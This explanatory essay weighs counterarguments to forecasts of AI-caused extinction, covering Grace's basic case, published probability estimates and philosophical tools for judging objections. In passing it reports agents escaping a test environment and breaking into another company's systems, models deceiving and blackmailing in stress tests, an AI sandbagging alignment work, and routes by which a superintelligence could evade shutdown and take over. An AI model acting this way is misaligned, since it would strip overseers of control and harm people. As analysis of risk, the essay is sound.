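# Evaluating counterarguments to forecasts of AI catastrophe

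## The forecasts of AI extinction and the argument behind them

An extinction forecast is a claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will kill all or nearly all humans, or has a stated probability of doing so. Estimates range from a few per cent to near certainty, and the forecasters include researchers at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Critics reply that the forecasts are mistaken or poorly supported, or that such numbers are useless. Judging a reply requires knowing which forecast it answers and what argument supports that forecast. Forecasters differ on both points more than the headlines suggest.

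### Superintelligence, misalignment and disempowerment

Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built it. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes several levels of AI leading up to it. The lowest is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Above that is AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. Then comes a system that could advance technology by a century in one year if it had its own laboratories and factories.

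The extinction argument does not strictly require AI to reach the top of that scale. The more important threshold is what Alexander calls the point of no return, past which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. An AI might pass it by becoming able to kill everyone outright, or by controlling so much of government and the economy that people could no longer coordinate against it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a related point in an essay quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He argued that an AI need not exceed all human capabilities to become very dangerous, only enough of them. So a critic cannot establish that AI will stay harmless just by showing that it will stay worse than people at some things.

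Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. In this argument, a system has a goal if it steers events towards some outcome across a range of circumstances, whether or not it has feelings or malice.

Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, with or without extinction. People might survive for a long time in a world whose course they could no longer affect. Some forecasters include that outcome in their estimates and others leave it out, which makes a large difference to the results.

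### The basic case

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the most convenient statement of the argument, setting out three premises before listing the holes Grace saw in them. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or comparably permanent ruin.) All three premises concern what happens if people build superhuman AI, so an unconditional forecast of extinction also needs the premise that people will build it.

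That premise is that somebody will build superhuman AI, and the obvious reason to expect this is that rich companies are trying to. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as writing in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". But the reviewer guessed that the projects then under way would produce systems that were superintelligent in some respects and well short of it in general. Alexander gives even odds on AGI by 2034, and even odds that the century-in-a-year system follows within ten years of AGI.

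Grace's outline begins with the premise that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. Grace's main reason is commercial. An AI without goals could do almost the same mental labour, but a person would have to work out what each objective required and ask the system for it. A goal-directed AI does that planning too, and customers will pay for this. The other reasons are that training may produce goal-directed systems that nobody meant to create, and that a system with somewhat inconsistent preferences may come under pressure to become more consistent, and so more single-minded.

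The next claim is that the AI's goals will be bad, in fact "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights", because nobody knows a procedure for giving a powerful AI a specific goal. Developers train a system until its behaviour looks right, but a system can behave well in training while pursuing something other than what the training was for. As Grace presents the argument, even a slightly wrong goal would be terrible because agents can compete for resources even when their goals seem compatible. Suppose one agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Everything could be a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two agents are rivals for energy. An agent that consistently maximises almost any large-scale goal has a reason to control whatever could help or hinder it, and humans both use resources and interfere. An AI with a bad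 goal may also serve its owners well for years before it causes obvious harm. Grace gives the example of an AI whose sole objective is to maximise a company's revenue, which might profit the company until it had gathered enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harmed everyone else.

The last premise is that badly motivated superhuman systems could take control of the future from humans. Grace describes a fast route and a slow one, either of which would be enough for the argument. On the fast route, an AI gains overwhelming abilities in technology or strategy, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that yields better AI systems. Alexander says the speed of this process is one of the biggest things he does not know, and he doubts that anyone else knows it either. On the slow route, AI systems gather money, influence and resources without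 any single dramatic event, because they are better at it than people, until little remains for people to decide. The Argument's reviewer found the premise that AI could take control the easiest to believe. The reviewer compared human plans for containing a superintelligence to the plan of a five-year-old who wants to trap a parent in a room and eat ice cream unseen, but cannot tell which parts of the plan give it away.

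If the premises hold, they lead to a future that AI controls and that humans would regard as worthless, but not quite to human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that extinction would follow because most things a superintelligence might do on a large scale would kill people as a side effect, for instance by using up the oxygen in the atmosphere or giving off too much waste heat. Others think extinction is much less certain to follow. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to literal human extinction. On that guess, a 20% chance of takeover would mean a 5% chance of extinction by this route.

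### Near certainty, a substantial chance, and a chance too large to ignore

People who accept some form of the basic case disagree widely about how much it establishes. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, are among the most confident. Their book, published in September 2025, is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title almost literally for superintelligence built with anything like present methods. The Argument's reviewer, who agrees with about half of the book, says they argue at length for three premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The reviewer says they also rely on two premises that they barely defend. The first, a stronger form of Grace's premise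 about goal-directedness, is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. The second is that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense.

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. They want a worldwide ban on building it, enforced like nuclear non-proliferation treaties. A reader who expected such a ban to be adopted and to hold could accept the whole book and still forecast survival. The reviewer also accepts the claim in the book's title, but bets that nobody will succeed in building superintelligence.

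Alexander thinks there is a substantial chance of extinction, but that it is not the most likely outcome. If companies worked on safety only as much as ordinary commercial incentives required, he would put the probability at 50% that the first AIs past the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity. Given the effort that companies actually make, he says 20%. Much of the difference comes from one argument. The least intelligent AI that could solve the alignment problem (making an AI's goals match human intentions) might be no smarter than the best human researchers, because a company could run millions of copies of it for what would amount to centuries of work. If that AI arrives before any AI passes the point of no return, it can solve the problem in time. Alexander acknowledges that alignment may be unusually hard to train for, because it is partly philosophical, and that a misaligned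 AI might deliberately do poor work on it. He also concedes that he is more optimistic than most specialists, probably because he does not understand their techniques well enough to see the flaws. The 20% is his own judgement, and he does not present it as the output of a model.

A person can also hold that the probability is uncertain, perhaps low, and still too large to ignore. The Argument's reviewer was unsure, both before and after reading the book, whether developers could shape an AI's goals well enough to keep it from killing people, and concluded without citing a probability that nobody should be building superintelligence. Others give low estimates, such as the 2.6% from the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. An objection that would refute a claim of near certainty may not weaken this position.

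### The Coxon resignation

Until recently this was mostly an argument among specialists. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in making a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, the post drew more than 125 million views.

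As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, but he did not call it fake. He held that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He wanted them to coordinate, and Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he thought a temporary ban on improving model capabilities might prove necessary. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Coxon described this as a warning shot.

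The response from inside Anthropic gave the episode its force. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the danger at more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

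Critics called the warnings hype. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report the suspicion that AI companies advertise the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours incumbents. The charge looks weak against Coxon, since he left after four months and Anthropic's stock vests only after six. His departure is weaker evidence about the motives of those who stayed. Even people who sincerely believe the forecasts could be wrong. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. His worry was a prediction that a company under pressure would come to cut corners.

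### Three current estimates

Hubinger's figure soon travelled alongside others as if they were all readings from one instrument. Set out with their terms, they look less alike.

| Source and date | Figure | Event | Condition | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | 20% | The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | Companies keep up their current safety effort | No end date |
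| 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, with no cause specified | None | Before 2100 |
| Evan Hubinger, quoted by CBS News, September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | None stated | Ten years |

The summit was a meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, but the question they answered did not mention AI, so a respondent who feared nuclear war could include that risk. The question also asked about extinction and disempowerment together, and respondents disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on the future.

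Alexander's 20% leaves most of that out. He gives a separate 30% chance that, if the first such AIs do not eliminate humanity, something else permanently curtails its potential, such as partly misaligned AIs, AIs loyal to an abhorrent regime, or a war on the way to superintelligence. If the 30% applies to the remaining 80% of cases, it adds 24 points, for a total of 44%. His 20% for the narrow event is below the summit's median, but the 44%, which covers something closer to the event its attendees had in mind, is above both their median and their mean.

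Forecasts also depend on whether they allow for a pause in AI development. Alexander thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed the danger, his 20% estimate should fall to 12%. He keeps it at 20% because he expects pauses mostly in worlds that were already safer, and because a pause mainly postpones the danger. His estimate has no end date, so delay alone doesn't lower it. He admits that he is rounding, and that his estimate is a few points higher without a pause and a few points lower when he allows for one.

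How Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years translates into a risk by 2100 depends on whether it recurs each decade or belongs to a single transition. If it recurred, it would compound to about 54% by 2100, far above the summit's median, but there is no particular reason to expect that. Hubinger regards the risk from existing models as low, and Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* ties his warning to future systems able to improve themselves. If the danger belongs to one transition, and that transition falls within the decade, 10% may be nearly all of the risk. He does not say in his post which he has in mind. His wording is also ambiguous, since he wrote that AI "could" kill all humans and then gave the figure, which most readers took as the probability that it will. The figure is his personal view, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* rightly stresses that Anthropic has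 assigned no such number.

The summit's average also depends on who attended. Most people who go to a conference on existential risk already think the risk deserves their attention. Even so, their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more, which pulls the mean far above the median.

### Why such forecasts are hard to dispute

A counterargument to an extinction forecast gives a reason to think extinction is less likely than the forecaster says, or a reason to stop relying on the argument that led to the forecast. It need not prove that humanity will survive. Grace describes "gaps" in the argument, meaning places where something necessary is missing, and allows that someone may be able to fill them or may already have.

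Gaps in the argument are fairly easy to find, but it is harder to judge how much a gap should change anyone's view, partly because the event has no precedent. An insurer can price a house fire because many houses have burned. No species on record has built a superintelligence, so both sides rely on analogies, and their conclusions depend heavily on which analogy they choose. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to an army of the 1800s facing a modern one. Someone who thinks of AI as a much better version of ChatGPT starts from different cases and reaches a different answer.

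Nor can anyone settle the matter by waiting for the outcome. If the forecast comes true, nobody will be left to record it. If ten years pass safely, a forecaster who said 10% can correctly reply that this left a 90% chance of survival. The claim of Yudkowsky and Soares remains untested until someone builds a superintelligence. VandeHei and Allen call the warnings from Anthropic's staff "impossible to validate or appraise". They are roughly right about validation, but researchers can appraise the forecast because some of its premises bear on things they can examine today. For example, Anthropic's own researchers have observed models behaving deceptively in stress tests and resorting to blackmail in simulated settings. These results bear on whether developers reliably get the goals they train for, though they show nothing directly about extinction, and Hubinger does not claim that they do.

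Finally, the forecast matters for decisions people have to make now. Any ban or pause would have to come before the point of no return, and so before anyone knew whether it was necessary. AI development continues while people withhold judgement. But stopping also has risks. Alexander, using what he calls fake numbers, supposes that during a 30-year pause humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through some slower social collapse, together almost as much as his figure for AI.

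## What a counterargument can attack

A counterargument to an extinction forecast can dispute the conclusion, a premise that leads to it, the support for a premise, or the action the forecaster recommends. A critic can easily refute one of these and claim to have refuted another. For example, showing that no treaty could stop superintelligence leaves open whether superintelligence would kill people. Nor is a bad argument in a forecaster's book, by itself, a reason to expect survival.

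Replies after Coxon's resignation attacked all four. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), Marcus denied the conclusion, at least for the near term. Richard Seymour denied a premise in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), writing that a large language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. The newsletter Big Technology attacked the support, describing estimates such as Hubinger's 10% as guesswork. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar quoted in Prospect magazine in October 2026, objected to the action because he thinks regulators who plan for a "future fantasy" will neglect the technology they already have.

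Seymour's objection shows why it matters which premise a critic denies. He is right that a language model need not have an inner life, but the basic case uses "goal" in a sense that doesn't require one. Even a thermostat has a modest goal in that sense. Seymour's better point is that such a goal is just a regularity that researchers observe in a system's output, so it cannot cause the system to adopt further goals such as self-preservation. Whether a system's goal can lead it to adopt others is partly a question about behaviour. In the Hugging Face break-in, as Big Technology describes it, hundreds of agents coordinated to exploit security gaps in pursuit of a testing goal. So agents can take intermediate steps that nobody wanted, though such steps are far from a lasting drive to survive or to control resources.

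### Rebutting and undercutting objections

The philosopher John Pollock studied defeasible reasoning, which makes a conclusion reasonable without guaranteeing it. New information can force a person to give up the conclusion while still accepting every premise. All forecasting is defeasible because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* points out, a forecaster has to presume that no unknown factor will interfere.

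Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes two ways to defeat such an argument. A rebutting objection gives a reason to think the conclusion false. An undercutting objection gives a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case, without giving any reason to think the conclusion false. In Pollock's example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, rebuts this conclusion by saying that not all swans are white. Then Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts the argument from Herbert's remark, because the listener no longer has a reason to believe Herbert but has no reason to think he is wrong either, since an incompetent ornithologist may still be right by accident.

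Blake Richards and colleagues made a rebutting objection in 2023 when they argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, and so would want to preserve humanity. If they are right, that is a reason to expect survival. Big Technology's complaint about guesswork is an undercutting objection. If Hubinger has no method that yields 10%, his figure is no reason to believe the risk is 10%, but the lack of a method is no reason to believe it is 1% either. Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but still says it would be unwise to dismiss the fears.

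Pollock treats a conclusion as either defeated or not, whereas forecasters work with probabilities. A successful undercutting objection returns a forecaster's estimate to what it would have been without the discredited reason. That estimate might be low, but the critic has to argue for this separately.

Rebutting has a drawback, because the two arguments count against each other. If Jones says it is raining and Smith, who is equally reliable, says it is not, Pollock thinks the listener should believe neither. So if a critic's argument for survival is only as good as the forecaster's argument for extinction, readers should accept neither conclusion. Undercutting the forecaster's argument avoids this problem because the critic doesn't have to defend a rival conclusion.

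By Pollock's rules, an argument fails if any inference in it fails, but a conclusion stands as long as one argument for it survives. An objection to one of a forecaster's reasons therefore does more damage if the reasons are steps in a single argument than if they are separate arguments for the same conclusion. Its effect also depends on what the reader's belief is based on. Philosophers disagree about how a theory of defeaters should account for this. Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutting defeater works only in combination with a belief about what one's own belief is based on, and Casullo (2016) rejects that claim in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. On any account, though, discrediting Hubinger's number should not change the belief of a reader who never relied on it.

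### The arguments, the title and the policy

Much criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) fails to distinguish these targets. In *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kendiukhov (2025) separates three claims: that the book's arguments are sound, that its title is true (with "it" meaning superintelligence), and that its policy of shutting down development is correct. He complains that critics reject the title and the policy mainly because they dislike the arguments.

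He is right that this doesn't follow. Refuting the arguments removes support for the title but doesn't show that it is false, since people often give bad arguments for true claims. Refuting the title doesn't necessarily refute the policy either. If superintelligence would kill everyone in only a third of cases, the title would be false, but a ban might still be sensible. Refuting the policy also doesn't refute the title, because superintelligence would be just as dangerous if nobody could enforce a ban. Kendiukhov adds that calling a shutdown unrealistic doesn't show that it is undesirable. That is true, but a government deciding where to spend its effort has to consider both feasibility and desirability.

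He overreaches when he says that the title would still hold if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments were wrong. His reason is that developers must solve many hard, independent problems at once, under time pressure. Suppose there are twenty such problems, each with a 10% chance of going unsolved with fatal results. The chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If critics then show that nineteen are not real problems, the chance falls to 10%. That may be enough to justify the policy, but the title would be false as a claim of near-certainty. The title would hold only if the remaining problem were almost certain to be fatal by itself.

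Kendiukhov asks critics to explain how they get from flaws in the arguments to rejecting the probability or the policy. They might think the flaws push the probability below some threshold, or that the policy has such large downsides that only certainty could justify it. If they reject only the arguments, he wants them to say so. The same question applies to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which examines each step from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment. Refuting a step would weaken any argument that uses it. But Grace's slow route to disempowerment needs no explosion, so disproving the explosion would not rule out that route.

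### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct three objections that had circulated mostly in newspapers, blogs and interviews. They don't claim that any particular critic holds the full versions. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.) The first objection, the Distraction Argument, goes roughly as follows:

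1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, leads AI companies to frame discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.

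The argument that extinction warnings distract people from other issues is an objection to directing public attention to extinction. Even a sound version of it would not be evidence against the forecast, because a true warning can still be a distraction.

Swoboda and colleagues find the causal claims in the opening premise the least supported. The success of ChatGPT explains both the alarm and the growth in funding for generative AI, which nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down risks. As for politicians, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that attention is zero-sum, though they concede some real trade-offs. For example, removing biased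 and toxic material from training data might not reduce the risk of extinction.

A defender could answer that even if attention to present harms has grown, it may have grown less than it would have without the talk of extinction. Figures on current attention to these harms cannot settle that, but an experiment can test part of it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All of them then rated various outcomes of AI. In the first experiment, the existential threat headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause existential catastrophe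 by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the belief that AI could cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered it.

The other results were less clear. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After statistical adjustment, the P-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. The authors conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a little weaker than the claim in their title.

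This counts against the idea that frightening headlines make individual readers care less about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can hide documented harms. A defender of the Distraction Argument should therefore apply it to legislatures and grant-makers, and would need evidence about them.

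Extinction warnings also face a practical objection that doesn't depend on any claim about distraction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that such warnings had not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote ten months before Coxon's posts, so their claim about mobilisation may need revising. Either way, their argument is advice about how to campaign, which someone who thinks extinction is likely could follow.

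### The Argument from Human Frailty

Another common reply is that the real problem is people. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* gives a recent version, in which AI might help to end humanity through autonomous weapons or weapons of mass destruction, but in every plausible case "the issue is humans". Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning like this:

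1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, such as recklessness, ignorance, malice or bad regulation.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in that way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If all this is true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of AI takeover.
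6. So there is little need to do so.

This argument also ends in a claim about action, but it relies on a premise about where the danger comes from. The weakest step, according to the paper, is the move from "we should reduce human frailty anyway" to "we need not study takeover". Someone has to work out which frailties matter most, and that may require studying takeover scenarios in detail. A society can also do both, unless the argument's defender can show that this would take too many resources.

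They also doubt that frailty is always necessary. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still together produce something dangerous. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is a human frailty. But if every bad outcome counts as the result of frailty once its causes are traced back far enough, the opening premise is trivially true and gives no guidance on what to do.

The defender would probably do best to claim less. Better computer security, clearer lines of responsibility and stricter rules on autonomous weapons would help whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence, so a government with a small budget might reasonably start with them. This argument is about priorities. Somebody could check it by comparing costs and benefits, and it doesn't imply that work on takeover is pointless. It also doesn't address the authors' worry that people may be unable to overcome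 their limitations well enough. The authors point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the field's most eminent researchers, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

The last of the three comes closest to the forecast itself. It accepts that superintelligence is possible and might have goals that conflict with ours, and it denies that disaster follows:

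1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the whole economy and to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, as well as the chance to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well.

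The argument is against the premise that misaligned AI could prevail over humans, and so against the conclusion that depends on it. But it shows only that people could prevent extinction. To rebut a forecast, the critic must also show that they probably would, and even that is consistent with a forecast of 20% risk, since a forecaster who gives that number already thinks people will probably prevent extinction.

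Swoboda and colleagues attack the claim that every checkpoint offers a real opportunity to intervene. They doubt this most for checkpoints after somebody has built a superintelligence, because such a system could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the decision whether to build it a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then cooperate. New abilities often surprise developers, and they note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter.

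A defender has two decent answers. The first is that much of the case against the late checkpoints comes from defining a superintelligence as far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, which implies that it will get past them. The first AI that tries to resist its makers may be much less capable, and the checkpoints might work against it. The forecaster would have to explain why people would not catch the weaker systems first, or would learn too little from catching them. The second answer is that the companies' behaviour in 2023 is weak evidence about how they would behave after a serious scare. According to Big Technology, politicians responded to the September 2026 warnings by calling for hearings and pauses. The defender still needs to know whether those calls will lead to anything that restrains development.

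### When a motive is evidence

Other objections concern the forecasters rather than their claims. The most common is that their warnings are marketing. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for the campaign Pull the Plug, calls them "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, is more careful. He allows that the risks may be real, but argues that a warning can work as an advertisement whether or not the speaker intends it, because a technology that could end civilisation sounds capable of handling office email. Seymour likewise does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say.

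Big Technology replies that these warnings make terrible marketing, since pauses and hearings threaten the growth AI companies need before they go public. It adds that whistleblowers may benefit from speaking out, through podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. So people on several sides have motives that could influence what they say.

A speaker's motive matters when it changes how likely they would be to say the same thing if it were false. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a reader starts with a 5% probability of catastrophe, and that an insider with nothing to gain would speak out with probability 60% if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. The ratio is three, so hearing the warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 14%. If the speaker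 instead profits from alarm and would give the warning with probability 60% either way, the ratio is one and the estimate should stay at 5%. Discovering the motive should therefore bring the reader from 14% back to 5%, but not to zero, because it is an undercutting objection like Simon's remark about Herbert.

The reasoning also works in the forecaster's favour. A contributor to The Point's *Dispatches from the present* raised his estimate of the danger because one person who had warned of it didn't seem to have the biases he suspected in others. That was reasonable, provided he didn't treat further warnings from the same circle as independent.

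A forecaster's competence matters as much as their motive, since an expert on training language models may know little about pandemics. Marcus thinks Coxon could report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe because he worked there, but that some of his other claims fall outside his expertise. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* raises the related point that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from.

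The motives of the people making an argument don't matter if others can check its premises. For example, critics can examine the experiments behind the claim that training can produce goals nobody intended, and the results will be the same whoever profits from them. When only a company can see the evidence, its motives do matter, because outsiders are relying on its word. Motives also matter for Hubinger's 10%. He gave no premises from which anyone could derive it, so readers who accept it are mostly trusting him. Accepting Grace's outline of the basic case doesn't require trusting anyone in particular.

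Defenders of the forecasts should follow the same rule. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort sceptics by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" and say they will implicitly reveal the critics' motivations. They later admit they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda. Some critics do have obvious interests. Nick Clegg was an executive at Meta, which builds AI, when he dismissed speculative predictions and asked for attention to current problems. His job is a reason to give his word less weight, but it doesn't make his argument any more likely to be wrong.

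### Science fiction, religion and the framing objection

Prospect traces the idea of artificial beings that turn on their makers from *Frankenstein* through Karel Čapek's 1920 play *RUR*, in which manufactured workers wipe out humanity, to the *Terminator* films. This history may help explain why people find the scenario easy to imagine. Anyone who believes it mainly because it feels vivid should believe it less after learning that the vividness came from fiction. But novelists have also written about pandemics and nuclear war, so a danger can appear in fiction and still be real.

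The comparison with religion is similar. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) cites a Washington Post article that quoted critics as saying the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". If the critics mean that believers are fervent and close-knit, the comparison bears on how much to trust the believers' agreement. If they mean that no evidence could change believers' minds, they are claiming that the forecast can't be tested, and they would have to show this from the forecast itself.

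Prospect goes further and says that the real counterargument concerns the framing rather than the numbers. It argues that the AI industry has set the terms of debate for years, helped by old stories about intelligent machines and a myth of geniuses whose work nobody else can understand. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Interviewers treat insiders with awe and put their critics in a "sceptics box". When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Bender (2026) also objects to the term "artificial intelligence", arguing that it was a marketing term from the start, which John McCarthy and his co-authors needed for a grant proposal.

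This is a strong objection to deferring to people who build AI, since building a system does not qualify someone to predict what it will do to the world. A broadcaster that assumes otherwise gives its audience a poor reason to be afraid. But the objection doesn't refute the forecast, because how a belief spread doesn't show whether it is true. Prospect also argues that "artificial general intelligence" names an arbitrary collection of commercially useful skills, which does bear on a premise of the forecast. The basic case can still hold if that is right, because it doesn't depend on AI matching every human ability.

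Bender proposes consulting many more kinds of experts to counter the power that technology companies are gathering. Forecasters also have reason to want this, because their scenarios often involve engineered diseases or attacks on infrastructure, and virologists and power engineers can judge better than AI researchers whether those would work.

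## Why refuting a weak version leaves the forecast standing

A critic can target a premise the forecast needs but answer a weak version of it. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) traces September's alarm to a few episodes in which AI systems seemed to escape their makers and go hacking. The columnist replies that the systems never left human control, because people encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching. If this is right about every episode, it answers anyone who inferred extinction from the break-ins alone. But Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later ones, so he could accept the whole reply and keep his figure.

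### Straw men, weak men, hollow men and steel men

Philosophers who study argument name three kinds of easy target. A straw man is a position the opponent does not hold, attacked in place of the one they do. A weak man is a real but poor version of the opponent's case, attacked as if it were the best one. A hollow man is a position the critic makes up and attributes to unnamed people.

In *Straw man*, Aikin and Casey (2017) say that all of these misrepresent the overall state of a dispute. A critic can therefore quote accurately and still mislead. If a critic reproduces the worst paragraph of a forecaster's book word for word, readers will assume that the forecasters have nothing better. Aikin and Casey point out that readers can notice this only if they already know the actual state of the dispute, and newcomers don't. The critic also rarely needs to fool the opponent. In *Fooling the Victim*,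 Stevens (2021) quotes Aikin and Casey's earlier remark that straw men usually address an audience of onlookers, as most argument about AI on television does.

A steel man is the opponent's case in the strongest form the critic can give it. Building one is usually good practice, but a critic can also strengthen an argument inappropriately, which Aikin and Casey (2016) call an "iron man" in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*. For example, if a critic politely treated Coxon's warning as the claim that AI risk deserves more research, nobody would examine his date, the end of the decade. A critic who wants to know whether Coxon is right should therefore answer Coxon's own claim, but finding out whether there is any serious danger requires answering the best case anyone has made.

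### The version that assumes least

The best argument for a forecast is usually the one that assumes least. Two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone, so each further assumption gives an argument another way to fail. A forecaster who relies on superintelligence by 2030, a sudden intelligence explosion and molecular machines can be wrong about any of them. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, for instance, Alexander avoids a dispute about the nature of intelligence by assuming only that GPT models will keep getting smarter, in the ordinary sense of the word, until they pass humans.

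The minimal version of a case assumes as little as possible while still supporting the action it recommends. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tried to write one down for the Effective Altruism Forum. In outline:

1. People will develop superintelligence sooner or later. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
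2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, the gradual disempowerment of humanity is a credible concern.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction. Such risks call for urgent investigation and precautions.
5. So the risk from AI calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

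Chappell then asks those who disagree which premise they reject. To answer, they have to say whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. He had noticed that he usually couldn't tell which view other philosophers held when they dismissed the risk.

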